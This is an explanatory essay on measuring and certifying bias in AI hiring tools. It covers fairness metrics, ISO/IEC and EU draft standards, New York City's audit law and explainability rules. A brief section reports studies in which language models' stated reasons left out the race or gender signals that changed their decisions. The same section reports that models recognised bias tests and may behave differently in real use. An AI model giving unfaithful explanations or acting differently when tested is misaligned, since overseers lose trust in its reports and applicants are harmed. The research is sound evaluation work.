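Some evidence supports ProPublica's criticism. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge. The base rates are also open to doubt, because they count arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property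 crimes in 2015. If the police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, a tool can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still misjudge who is dangerous.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the data have another flaw, a mistake in assembling the data set that raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the predictive values, on which Northpointe's defence relied, but hardly changes the false-positive and false-negative rates. An auditor who checked only PPV would therefore have used the less reliable numbers.

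### Choosing by harm, and accepting near misses

Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which condition to give up. One sensible way to decide is to consider how each kind of error affects people. Chouldechova does this for a simple sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the difference in false-positive rates multiplied by the gap between those two penalties. With ProPublica's rates and a range of 0 to 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. Predictive equality is therefore the first metric to check for anyone who thinks the worst error is punishing people who would not reoffend.

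In hiring, a positive decision is a benefit, so false negatives hurt applicants most. That favours equal opportunity, which the example tool satisfies perfectly. False positives hurt the employer, who may prefer predictive parity. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, where it may be desirable or legally required to take people in equal proportion, but hard to justify for predicting crime. I think few people would want the same share of each race labelled dangerous regardless of the facts.

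The choice also matters less when the groups have similar shares of qualified people. If 45% of group B were qualified instead of 25%, the same tool with the same error rates would have a PPV of 77% in group B and 80% in group A, and would select 47% of group B and 50% of group A. Few employers would object to either gap, and few audits would have enough data to detect them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that scores can nearly meet all three fairness conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

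Even with larger differences, a tolerance on one metric allows a considerably wider range of values on the others. In the original example, matching group A's PPV of 80% at a TPR of 80% would require a false-positive rate of 7% in group B. If the vendor accepts a PPV of 70% in group B, the false-positive rate can be 11%. Chouldechova finds the same in the COMPAS data, where allowing even a small difference in PPV makes a wide range of error rates possible. She suggests that letting PPV differ may be the best option in some cases, because holding it fixed can have serious drawbacks. Equalising both PPV and false-positive rates in Broward County would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

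So a bias standard is compatible with the impossibility results as long as it doesn't demand every kind of equality at once. Whoever writes it must therefore say which gaps matter most and how large they may be.

### What the ISO/IEC documents leave open

ISO/IEC's 2021 report on bias, TR 24027, lists metrics but does not specify which to use, which suits a technical report because such documents contain no requirements. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023), a presentation by a delegate to the standards committees, lists the report's contents as definitions, 23 types of bias, assessment processes and possible treatments. One vendor can use equalised odds and a competitor can use demographic parity, and both can cite TR 24027 as their source.

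A later technical specification, TS 12791, does contain requirements. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), requires an organisation to set its tolerances before evaluating the system, make its acceptance criteria testable, and justify them in writing. Criteria for the system's outputs must be quantitative. The organisation must compare how correct the outputs are for different groups, explain any differences to the people concerned, and document why it chose its metrics. It must also test extreme inputs for each group at risk. For the metrics themselves, the draft refers back to TR 24027.

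The vendor would have to defend its 0.60 target, as under EN 18286, but the draft sets no preferred metric or limit. It mentions a maximum false-positive or false-negative rate only as an example of what stakeholders might specify. Because the draft emphasizes correctness, the vendor could also rely on overall accuracy. The example tool is right about 80% of the time in each group, so the vendor would have no difference to explain. A tool that rejected every applicant from group B would still be right 75% of the time.

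The draft leaves the choice of treatment just as open, though different treatments can favour different definitions of fairness. Training a model to reduce its errors and raise its impact ratios together moves it towards demographic parity. Adversarial training does the same: a second model tries to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, and training continues until the second model fails. Separate classifiers for different groups could serve almost any of the definitions. A vendor that chooses a treatment has therefore often chosen a definition of fairness too, perhaps without noticing. The draft sensibly recommends using several metrics together to get a fuller picture and avoid gaming, but the vendor still needs a rule for when the metrics conflict.

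EU law doesn't supply one either. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026), the AI Act mentions fairness in its recitals but imposes no fairness requirement, and the final text omits a fairness principle the European Parliament proposed. Davis and Schwemer expect any practical content to come from harmonised standards or related duties such as non-discrimination.

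### Why language models are harder to test

TS 12791 covers classification (sorting things into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). A CV tool may instead send each application to a large language model, which responds to written instructions, or prompts. The same model can score a CV, rank ten, summarise one for the recruiter or suggest a salary. A confusion matrix requires a decision and a correct answer to compare it with, but a summary has no single correct answer.

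For generative AI, the draft only briefly recommends using benchmarks, prompts that switch a person's demographic group, and prompts with very little context. One benchmark it names, BBQ, consists of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. Such scores are easy to produce and compare, but a model that avoids stereotypes on a benchmark may still rank CVs unfairly. *BiAxisBias* (2026) cites several studies in which conclusions about a model changed with the wording, formatting or answer design. Measurement problems are not limited to bias. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only about half of the articles discussed validity, and that nearly all had a weakness in at least one area.

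Changing the demographic group on a real CV comes closer to the vendor's problem. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how much the results depend on the rest of the prompt. They told each model to act as a screening agent and gave it CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and the figures are averages over the four. With simple prompts like those in earlier studies, the gaps in interview rates were at most about 2 percentage points. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

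With those details, gaps reached up to 12 points, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an openly available model, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but deleting it left the gap about the same size.

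The model's written explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the demographic signal, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In the open models, they located the directions in internal activity that corresponded to race and gender and moved them to a neutral midpoint, which brought the gaps below 2.5 points. Their prompts were simpler than real hiring and mostly lacked a detailed job description, so the study shows that context can change the result, but not how large the gap would be at a particular employer.

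The choice of model affects bias as much as the prompt does. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles each. The profiles in a pair were identical except for names typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, compared with a 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with human employers. Every later model showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names, which reached 3.01 points for a small Llama model. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap on race or gender. Replacing the underlying model could therefore reverse the direction of bias in a vendor's product, even if the vendor's own code stayed the same.

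Newer models may be less biased. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple tests. But they used minimal prompts, with which Karvonen and Marks also found little bias, so it is unclear whether adding a careers page would produce gaps in these models.

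Whether a system appears biased also depends on which output the tester examines. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history, education and skills but different signals of gender and ethnicity. All five models they tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The lists of recommended jobs differed much less systematically, with slightly more management jobs for men. Part of the salary gap came from descriptions the researchers had deliberately added, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. Whether a response to those words counts as gender bias depends on the definition, since a recruiter might consider them relevant.

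Averages can also hide problems. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries and found that when the name changed, the facts stayed largely stable but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. An impact ratio could therefore be close to 1 even if some applicants lost an interview because of their name.

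Sometimes the design of a bias test creates the gap between groups. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine models compare pairs of CVs. When the instructions forbade ties, the models strongly favoured whichever CV came first, and the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. Most models called at least 94% of the pairs equal when ties were allowed, and the apparent discrimination vanished. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured. When asked an open question about the purpose of an obvious bias test, their models also described it as a fairness test 89% of the time, so good behaviour on such a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

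To test the CV tool, an auditor would therefore need the vendor's actual prompt and model version, realistic job adverts, and CVs in varied order. Vohra and Ravikiran also recommend planting a known disparity to see whether the test can find it. In their triage data, the method recovered a planted gap of half a rank position almost exactly, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of a tenth of a position or less from zero.

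## Turning a bias metric into a pass mark

Choosing a metric doesn't give the CV vendor a test that the tool can pass or fail. Somebody must also decide which groups to compare, whose results to count, how large a gap to accept, and how certain the assessor must be that the true gap is no larger. Any of these decisions can change whether the tool passes. US employers have a familiar number to start from when deciding how large a gap to accept.

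### The four-fifths rule

US federal agencies published the four-fifths rule in 1978, in joint guidelines on how employers select staff. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, the agencies will generally regard this as "evidence of adverse impact" (quoted in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Adverse impact means a practice works out worse for one group, whether or not anybody intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many of the federal laws against discrimination at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.80 is a reason to look more closely at an employer, but a higher ratio doesn't rule out adverse impact.

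The example tool satisfies equalised odds but fails this rule. It shortlists 50% of group A and 35% of group B, a ratio of 0.70, because half of group A was qualified but only a quarter of group B was. If a third of group B had been qualified, the same tool with the same error rates would have shortlisted 40% of them and just reached 0.80. A tool that made no mistakes would have an even lower ratio of 0.50, because it would shortlist 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

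You can't tell from a low ratio whether the fault lies in the tool, in a job advert that put off the best candidates from group B, or in the records that define "qualified". A low ratio is therefore a sensible reason to investigate, but a rather poor basis for deciding whether to certify the tool.

The ratio also gives odd results when a tool selects nearly everyone or hardly anyone. A filter that lets through 98% of group A and 90% of group B scores 0.92 and passes comfortably, but it rejects people in group B five times as often. Another filter that lets through 2% and 1.5% scores 0.75 and fails, although the rates differ by only half a percentage point. Hiring also usually involves several steps. If a CV ranker, an online test and a video interview each have a ratio of 0.85, each passes on its own, but the ratio for getting through all three is about 0.61. Gerchick and colleagues cite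 research on how auditing one tool in isolation can mislead.

Federal support for the rule is now in doubt. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, which very probably contain the rule. A certifier could still use 0.80 without them, but would have to defend the number on its merits.

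### How many applicants a verdict needs

Any observed ratio is an estimate from a limited number of people. Suppose the tool's true selection rate is 50% for both groups, and group A is so large that its observed rate is also 50%. Group B then fails the four-fifths rule if its observed rate is below 40%. If group B has 20 applicants, it fails when the tool shortlists seven or fewer of them, which happens by chance about 13% of the time. With 200 applicants, group B fails by chance about 0.2% of the time.

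Small samples also let bad tools pass, which matters more to applicants:

| Group B's true selection rate | True ratio | Chance of failing with 20 applicants | Chance of failing with 200 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 0.80 | 42% | 47% |
| 35% | 0.70 | 60% | 92% |

A tool with a true ratio of 0.70 would pass about 40% of the time if only 20 people from group B had applied. A tool whose true ratio is exactly at the threshold has a roughly even chance of passing, and more data won't change that.

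Even with 1,000 applicants in the hiring example, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.70 runs from about 0.60 to 0.82, so an assessor can't quite rule out a true ratio of 0.80 or higher. The verdict therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The tool passes if the assessor has to show that its ratio is below 0.80, but fails by a wide margin if the vendor has to show that it is above 0.80.

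Putting the burden of proof on the vendor protects applicants, but it means that even a fair tool needs a large sample to pass. At a selection rate of 50%, the vendor needs about 155 applicants in each group for the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.80 if the observed ratio is exactly 1, and about 615 in each if the ratio is 0.90. A tool that shortlists only one applicant in ten needs about 1,400 in each group, even if the observed rates are equal, because so few people are shortlisted. A vendor with one small client may never have that many applicants.

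### Small groups and combined groups

A tool can treat women about as well as men, and Black applicants about as well as white ones, and still treat Black women badly. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool selects 50 of the white women, 50 of the Black men, 40 of the white men and 35 of the Black women. It selects 45% of men and 42.5% of women, and 45% of white applicants and 42.5% of Black applicants, so both ratios are 0.94. But it selects Black women at 0.70 times the rate of the most-selected groups, which only a comparison of combined, or "intersectional", groups can show.

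Each additional characteristic used to define a group shrinks the sample. If half of the 400 people in group B are women, and a tenth of those women are over 55, only 20 people remain, and the test's false-alarm rate is 13% again.

Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. With ten groups of 20 applicants, all with a true selection rate of 50%, the chance that at least one group's observed rate falls below 40% is about 76%. The four-fifths rule makes this worse because it compares each group with the most-selected one. Among ten such groups, the highest observed rate would typically be around 67%. Four-fifths of that is about 54%, which is higher than every group's true rate. An assessor can correct for the number of comparisons, but the correction makes real discrimination harder to detect, especially in the smallest groups.

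New York City's law on hiring tools requires intersectional results but lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Precision depends on the number of people in a group and hardly at all on their share of the pool. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, the cutoff applies to groups of fewer than 20, which seems about right. But in a pool of 100,000, an auditor may leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a good test, and in a pool of 200, a group of five still counts. Gerchick and colleagues found that the exclusion frequently removed Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander applicants and American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. A certifier would do better to set a minimum head count and require the vendor to keep collecting data on small groups until they reach it.

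### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

All these calculations depend on each applicant's group, which firms often don't know because they never asked or the applicant declined to answer. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this can matter. They took the people whose group was unknown, assumed that all of them belonged to one group, and calculated that group's selection rate twice, first as if the tool had rejected them all and then as if it had selected them all. With *x* unknown applicants, the true rate lies between:

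selected / (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

Suppose the hiring example had another 100 applicants whose group was unknown. Group B's selection rate could be as low as 140 / 500, or 28%, or as high as 240 / 500, or 48%. Its ratio to group A's 50% rate could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.96.

These are extreme cases, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. They applied the method to published New York audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. The figure fell to 28% under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they had it for.

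A vendor can try to fill the gap with a proxy, such as a guess at ethnic origin from surname and postcode. Even a fairly accurate proxy can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose it misclassifies a random 20% of each group. Of the 440 people it labels as group B, 120 belong to group A, and the tool shortlisted half of those 120. The apparent selection rates become 39% for B and 48% for A, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82.

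Proxy errors that aren't random can make the measured gap too large or too small. A name-based proxy works best on people whose names clearly indicate their origin. If the tool marks down such names, the proxy is most accurate for the people the tool treats worst, so it could exaggerate the gap for the whole group. Names and postcodes are practically useless as proxies for disability.

The law limits how far a firm can solve the problem by asking applicants for personal information. EU data-protection law gives special protection to information about health and ethnic origin, but not to sex or age, which helps explain why a vendor's first bias target is likely to concern women. The AI Act's 2026 amendments let more companies use sensitive data to look for bias. This removes a legal obstacle for an employer that wants to run its own check of the CV tool, but the employer still has to collect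 the data, and an applicant may reasonably hesitate to disclose a disability to the company that is about to rank them.

The United States is moving towards collecting less demographic data about workers. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December to stop requiring large companies to submit annual reports on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers. Those reports covered employees, not applicants, so they never supplied the figures for an impact ratio. But New York City's law takes its list of groups from them, so the city may now have to write its own.

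### New York City's trial of compulsory measurement

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the main test so far of requiring firms to measure bias and publish the results. An employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The audit reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. It doesn't have to cover age or disability.

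Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without violating the law, although the employer might well be breaking other discrimination laws. Supporters of Local Law 144 expected publicity to discourage bias, because applicants could avoid biased employers and employers would want to avoid lawsuits. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), Illinois's amended human rights act has instead prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and also requires employers to give notice.

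For tools that score candidates, as the CV ranker does, New York's auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. This share is easy to compute but has little to do with how recruiters use a ranking. Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply, and 52% of group A and 47% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.90. If the recruiter interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them come from group A and 20 from group B, the interview rates are 13.3% and 5%. Their ratio is about 0.38, which the law doesn't require the audit to show.

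The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with the same CV ranker can have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives to the score. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) studied how employers used this discretion. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each.

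The researchers could confirm audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs to comply.

These figures don't prove that 95% of employers broke the law. Some had no such tool, some had decided theirs fell outside the definition, and some may have put the audit where no student could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one. Nobody can use the published audits to estimate how biased the city's hiring tools are either, because nobody knows how many tools are missing or why.

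Some evidence suggests that the missing audits show worse results. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.80. But in companion interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 before the students started looking, without explaining why.

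An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to publish it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, and the published audit would be useful evidence in it. If a law requires employers to publish a result but doesn't define an acceptable one, publishing gives them no protection.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier nine low ratios in 386 (2.3%), because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and all their combinations contains 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. None of the low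 ratios in the larger study came from comparing men and women alone.

A law with a pass mark would have to specify whether one low ratio among 23 counts as a failure, and define the ratio more precisely than New York did. Under the city's definition, no ratio can exceed 1 because the benchmark is always the group with the highest selection rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark.

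The data behind the ratios varied even more. An employer may rely on an audit that pools results from several companies using the same tool, so the figures on its website may include few or none of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, the law allows test data without specifying what it must look like. One audit used scores from a random-number generator. With enough numbers, such a test will make any tool look fair, because the scores are unrelated to race, sex or the tool itself. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

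Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department, a serious problem for a law that relies on complaints. When it judged possible violations, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

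The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that in 2026 the department also has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These changes should produce more and better audits, but they can't produce a pass mark because the department can only enforce the law as it stands.

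New York's experience partly supports compulsory measurement, because researchers can now examine more than a hundred sets of figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups, while outsiders had almost none before 2023. It is much less encouraging as a model for certification, because employers could choose whether the law applied to them, whose data to use and, in practice, whether to publish.

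### The draft European standard on bias

The EU's planned standard on bias, prEN 18283, addresses several of these problems by making the provider set its criteria before it runs the tests. The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026) describes the procedure in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes age, disability, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation as well as sex. For each risk, it chooses a metric and justifies the choice. It then fixes its tolerances for error before running any tests. All of this goes into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

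A profile for the CV ranker might include entries like these:

| Risk | Metric | Tolerance | What the vendor has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool overlooks qualified people in group B | Difference in true-positive rates | At most 5 percentage points | Each applicant's group, and who was qualified |
| Applicants over 55 rarely reach the shortlist | Impact ratio | At least 0.80 | Each applicant's age |
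| The tool marks down foreign names | Change in score when only the name changes | At most 1 point on average | Nothing about real applicants, since the vendor can write the CVs itself |

The draft clearly improves on the single target the vendor set under ISO/IEC 42001. Under the draft, the vendor can't leave out age and disability without explaining why they pose no risk, or run five metrics and report only the best result. Because a system can't optimise every bias metric at once, the draft allows a provider that picks equal opportunity to fail demographic parity, as long as it explains why it preferred one to the other.

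According to Napolitano, the draft's tests also put the burden of proof on the provider, who must show that a system is acceptable. Statistically, this presumably means that the vendor has to rule out a gap larger than its tolerance, which is much harder than failing to find one. The example tool shortlisted exactly 80% of the 300 qualified people in group A and 80% of the 100 in group B. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 9 points either way, so the vendor couldn't show that the true gap is within 5 points. It would need about 490 qualified people in each group. With group B's base rate of 25%, that means nearly 2,000 applicants from group B alone.

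A vendor knows roughly how much data it has before it writes its profile. If it has only 100 qualified people from group B, it can collect more data, or it can set the tolerance at 10 points and pass. The only obstacle to the second option is that the draft requires a justification, and an assessor might accept the true explanation that the vendor didn't have enough data for a stricter limit. A companion draft on risk management also leaves limits to providers. According to ELOT's *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue entry from the Greek standards body, that draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

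The scope also leaves the provider some room. According to the project page of DIN, the German standards body, the draft covers bias in the data, model and design choices, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That phrase includes the employer, who is the deployer here, but not applicants. The duty to consider the groups listed in the Charter should still bring in most of the risks that applicants would raise.

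The draft requires tests of the data and of the system's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. For the CV vendor, a data test would check whether the CVs used in training represent the people who will apply, and an output test would compare the scores and rankings the tool gives different groups. An outcome test would examine who got an interview or a job after the recruiter saw the ranking. One likely reason for the weaker wording is that the provider doesn't control the recruiter and may never see the employer's decisions.

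Still, some of the clearest cases of bias have been found by looking at outcomes. Napolitano recounts an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness into job adverts on Facebook. The adverts did not target either sex, but in France the platform showed those for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics to women 6% of the time. In 2025 the Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator both ruled that Facebook delivered job adverts in a discriminatory way. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling and argued that its system shows adverts to the people most likely to be interested. Under the draft standard, a provider could use the same argument in its bias profile to justify choosing a metric that measures interest or clicks.

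Applicants would not see that profile. Napolitano objects that people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider chose or what gap it considers acceptable, so they can't contest either. In New York, by contrast, the public can see the ratios, but employers don't have to explain why a ratio is good enough. A scheme could require publication of the metric, the tolerance, the result for each group and the reasons, and little of that would reveal how the model works.

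*How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024) explains to Europe's equality bodies that Article 77 of the AI Act gives public authorities that protect fundamental rights access to a provider's documentation, if their government has named them for the purpose and they need it for their work. If the documentation isn't enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange tests of the system. An equality body that suspected the CV ranker of marking down older applicants could check the tolerance the vendor had set for age, see how many people over 55 the vendor had included in its tests, and ask for a larger test.

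## Why explanation quality is hard to score

An equality body can check how the CV tool treats older applicants as a group, but an applicant ranked 140th wants to know why. The vendor's target is to give five reasons with every score, and it met that target last year. But software can attach five reasons to any score, so meeting the target doesn't show whether the reasons are true or whether anyone can use them. A better target would depend on what the explanation is for.

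### Four purposes, four tests

| Purpose | Who needs the explanation | What it has to do | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The vendor's engineers | Lead them to the cause of a wrong score | Plant a fault in the model and time how long they take to find it |
| Contesting a decision | The rejected applicant | Show which data counted and what would have changed the result | Edit the CV accordingly and run the tool again |
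| Oversight | The recruiter | Help decide when to overrule the ranking | Compare recruiters with and without explanations on CVs that the tool gets wrong |
| Audit | A certifier or regulator | Reveal whether the tool relies on something it shouldn't | Mix biased and unbiased models and count how many the auditor sorts correctly |

An explanation can pass one test of quality and fail another. A printout of 300 model weights might help an engineer find a bug, but it would be useless to a job applicant. If the applicant is told that three more years of experience would have got her an interview, she can act on that, but an auditor looking for age bias learns almost nothing from it.

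### What the standards and the law require

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), known as TS 6254, is the main international document on explainability. It covers the different objectives of users, developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", the people a system makes decisions about. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" understand the reasons for a system's behaviour, so anyone applying the definition has to name the audience. It describes the available methods and gives guidance on which objectives they suit, but it doesn't set a minimum quality for explanations.

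The March 2025 draft from ISO/IEC distinguishes a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a "justification", which only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision. An explanation can be based on either. Suppose the ranker marks an applicant down for her postcode, and she also lacks a driving licence that the job requires. The missing licence would justify the low score even if it had no effect on the score. Under this wording, the vendor's five reasons could be reasonable and still have nothing to do with how the tool works.

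*Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) and its European edition, EN ISO/IEC 12792, set out the information that an organisation might disclose about a system, its models and its data sets. This includes intended purposes, functional limitations, the features a model extracts from its input, and how the provider verified the system. Two vendors that follow the taxonomy will describe their tools in comparable terms, which helps a buyer, but one tool's explanations may still be much better than the other's.

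The AI Act gives different rights to employers and applicants. Under Article 13, in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, the provider must give the organisation using the system instructions that include the accuracy it tested for, the metrics it used and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups. The instructions must also describe any technical measures that help users interpret the output.

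Applicants have to rely on Article 86. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask for an explanation if an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system (most kinds are covered), the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". In the CV case this duty falls on the employer, which may know no more about the model than the applicant does. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

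A court has already interpreted an older right in EU data-protection law. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had given her a poor automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), the Austrian court found clear signs that this information was wrong, because the score she received showed very good credit standing while the actual profiling treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether her own was consistent.

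The Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the company must explain the discrepancy between the two results. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

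"Actually applied" requires faithfulness, meaning that an explanation must reflect what really drove the output. The driving licence would not satisfy this requirement. The judgment concerns automated decisions, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover a ranking that a recruiter seriously reviews. Article 86 doesn't have this gap because it also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output.

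### Three ways to explain a score

The simplest way to explain a score is to use a model that people can read. Suppose the ranker gives five points for each year of relevant experience and 30 points for a professional licence. An applicant with four years and a licence gets 50 points, and anyone can check the sum. A short decision tree can be checked the same way. The scoring rule is the explanation, so the explanation must be faithful to the model.

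If the model is too complex to read, the vendor can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its score. The most common kind, feature attribution, divides the difference between this applicant's score and a reference score among the features of her CV. If the average applicant has six years of experience and half of all applicants hold a licence, the average score is 45. Feature attribution then assigns −10 to our applicant's experience and +15 to her licence, which add up to the five points by which her score exceeds the average.

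A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. For example, it might tell a rejected job applicant that three more years of experience would have raised her score to the 65 points needed for the shortlist. The Court of Justice had this kind of information in mind. Such an explanation can be true without revealing much about the model, since other changes might have worked just as well.

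### One score, two explanations

Attribution is easy for a model that simply adds up points. For other models, the usual approach comes from a 1950s solution to the problem of dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, applies it to features. Let v(S) be the score one would expect knowing only the features in a set S. The Shapley value of feature *i*, out of *n* features, is:

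φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out feature *i*. It equals the average change in the expected score when *i* is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. Two features have only two possible orders, so each order counts for half.

Now suppose that half the applicants live in Northside and belong to group A, and the other half live in Southside and belong to group B. The model receives both postcode and ethnicity but uses only postcode, giving 80 points to Northside and 60 to Southside. The average is 70, so a Southside applicant's explanation has to divide −10 points between the two inputs.

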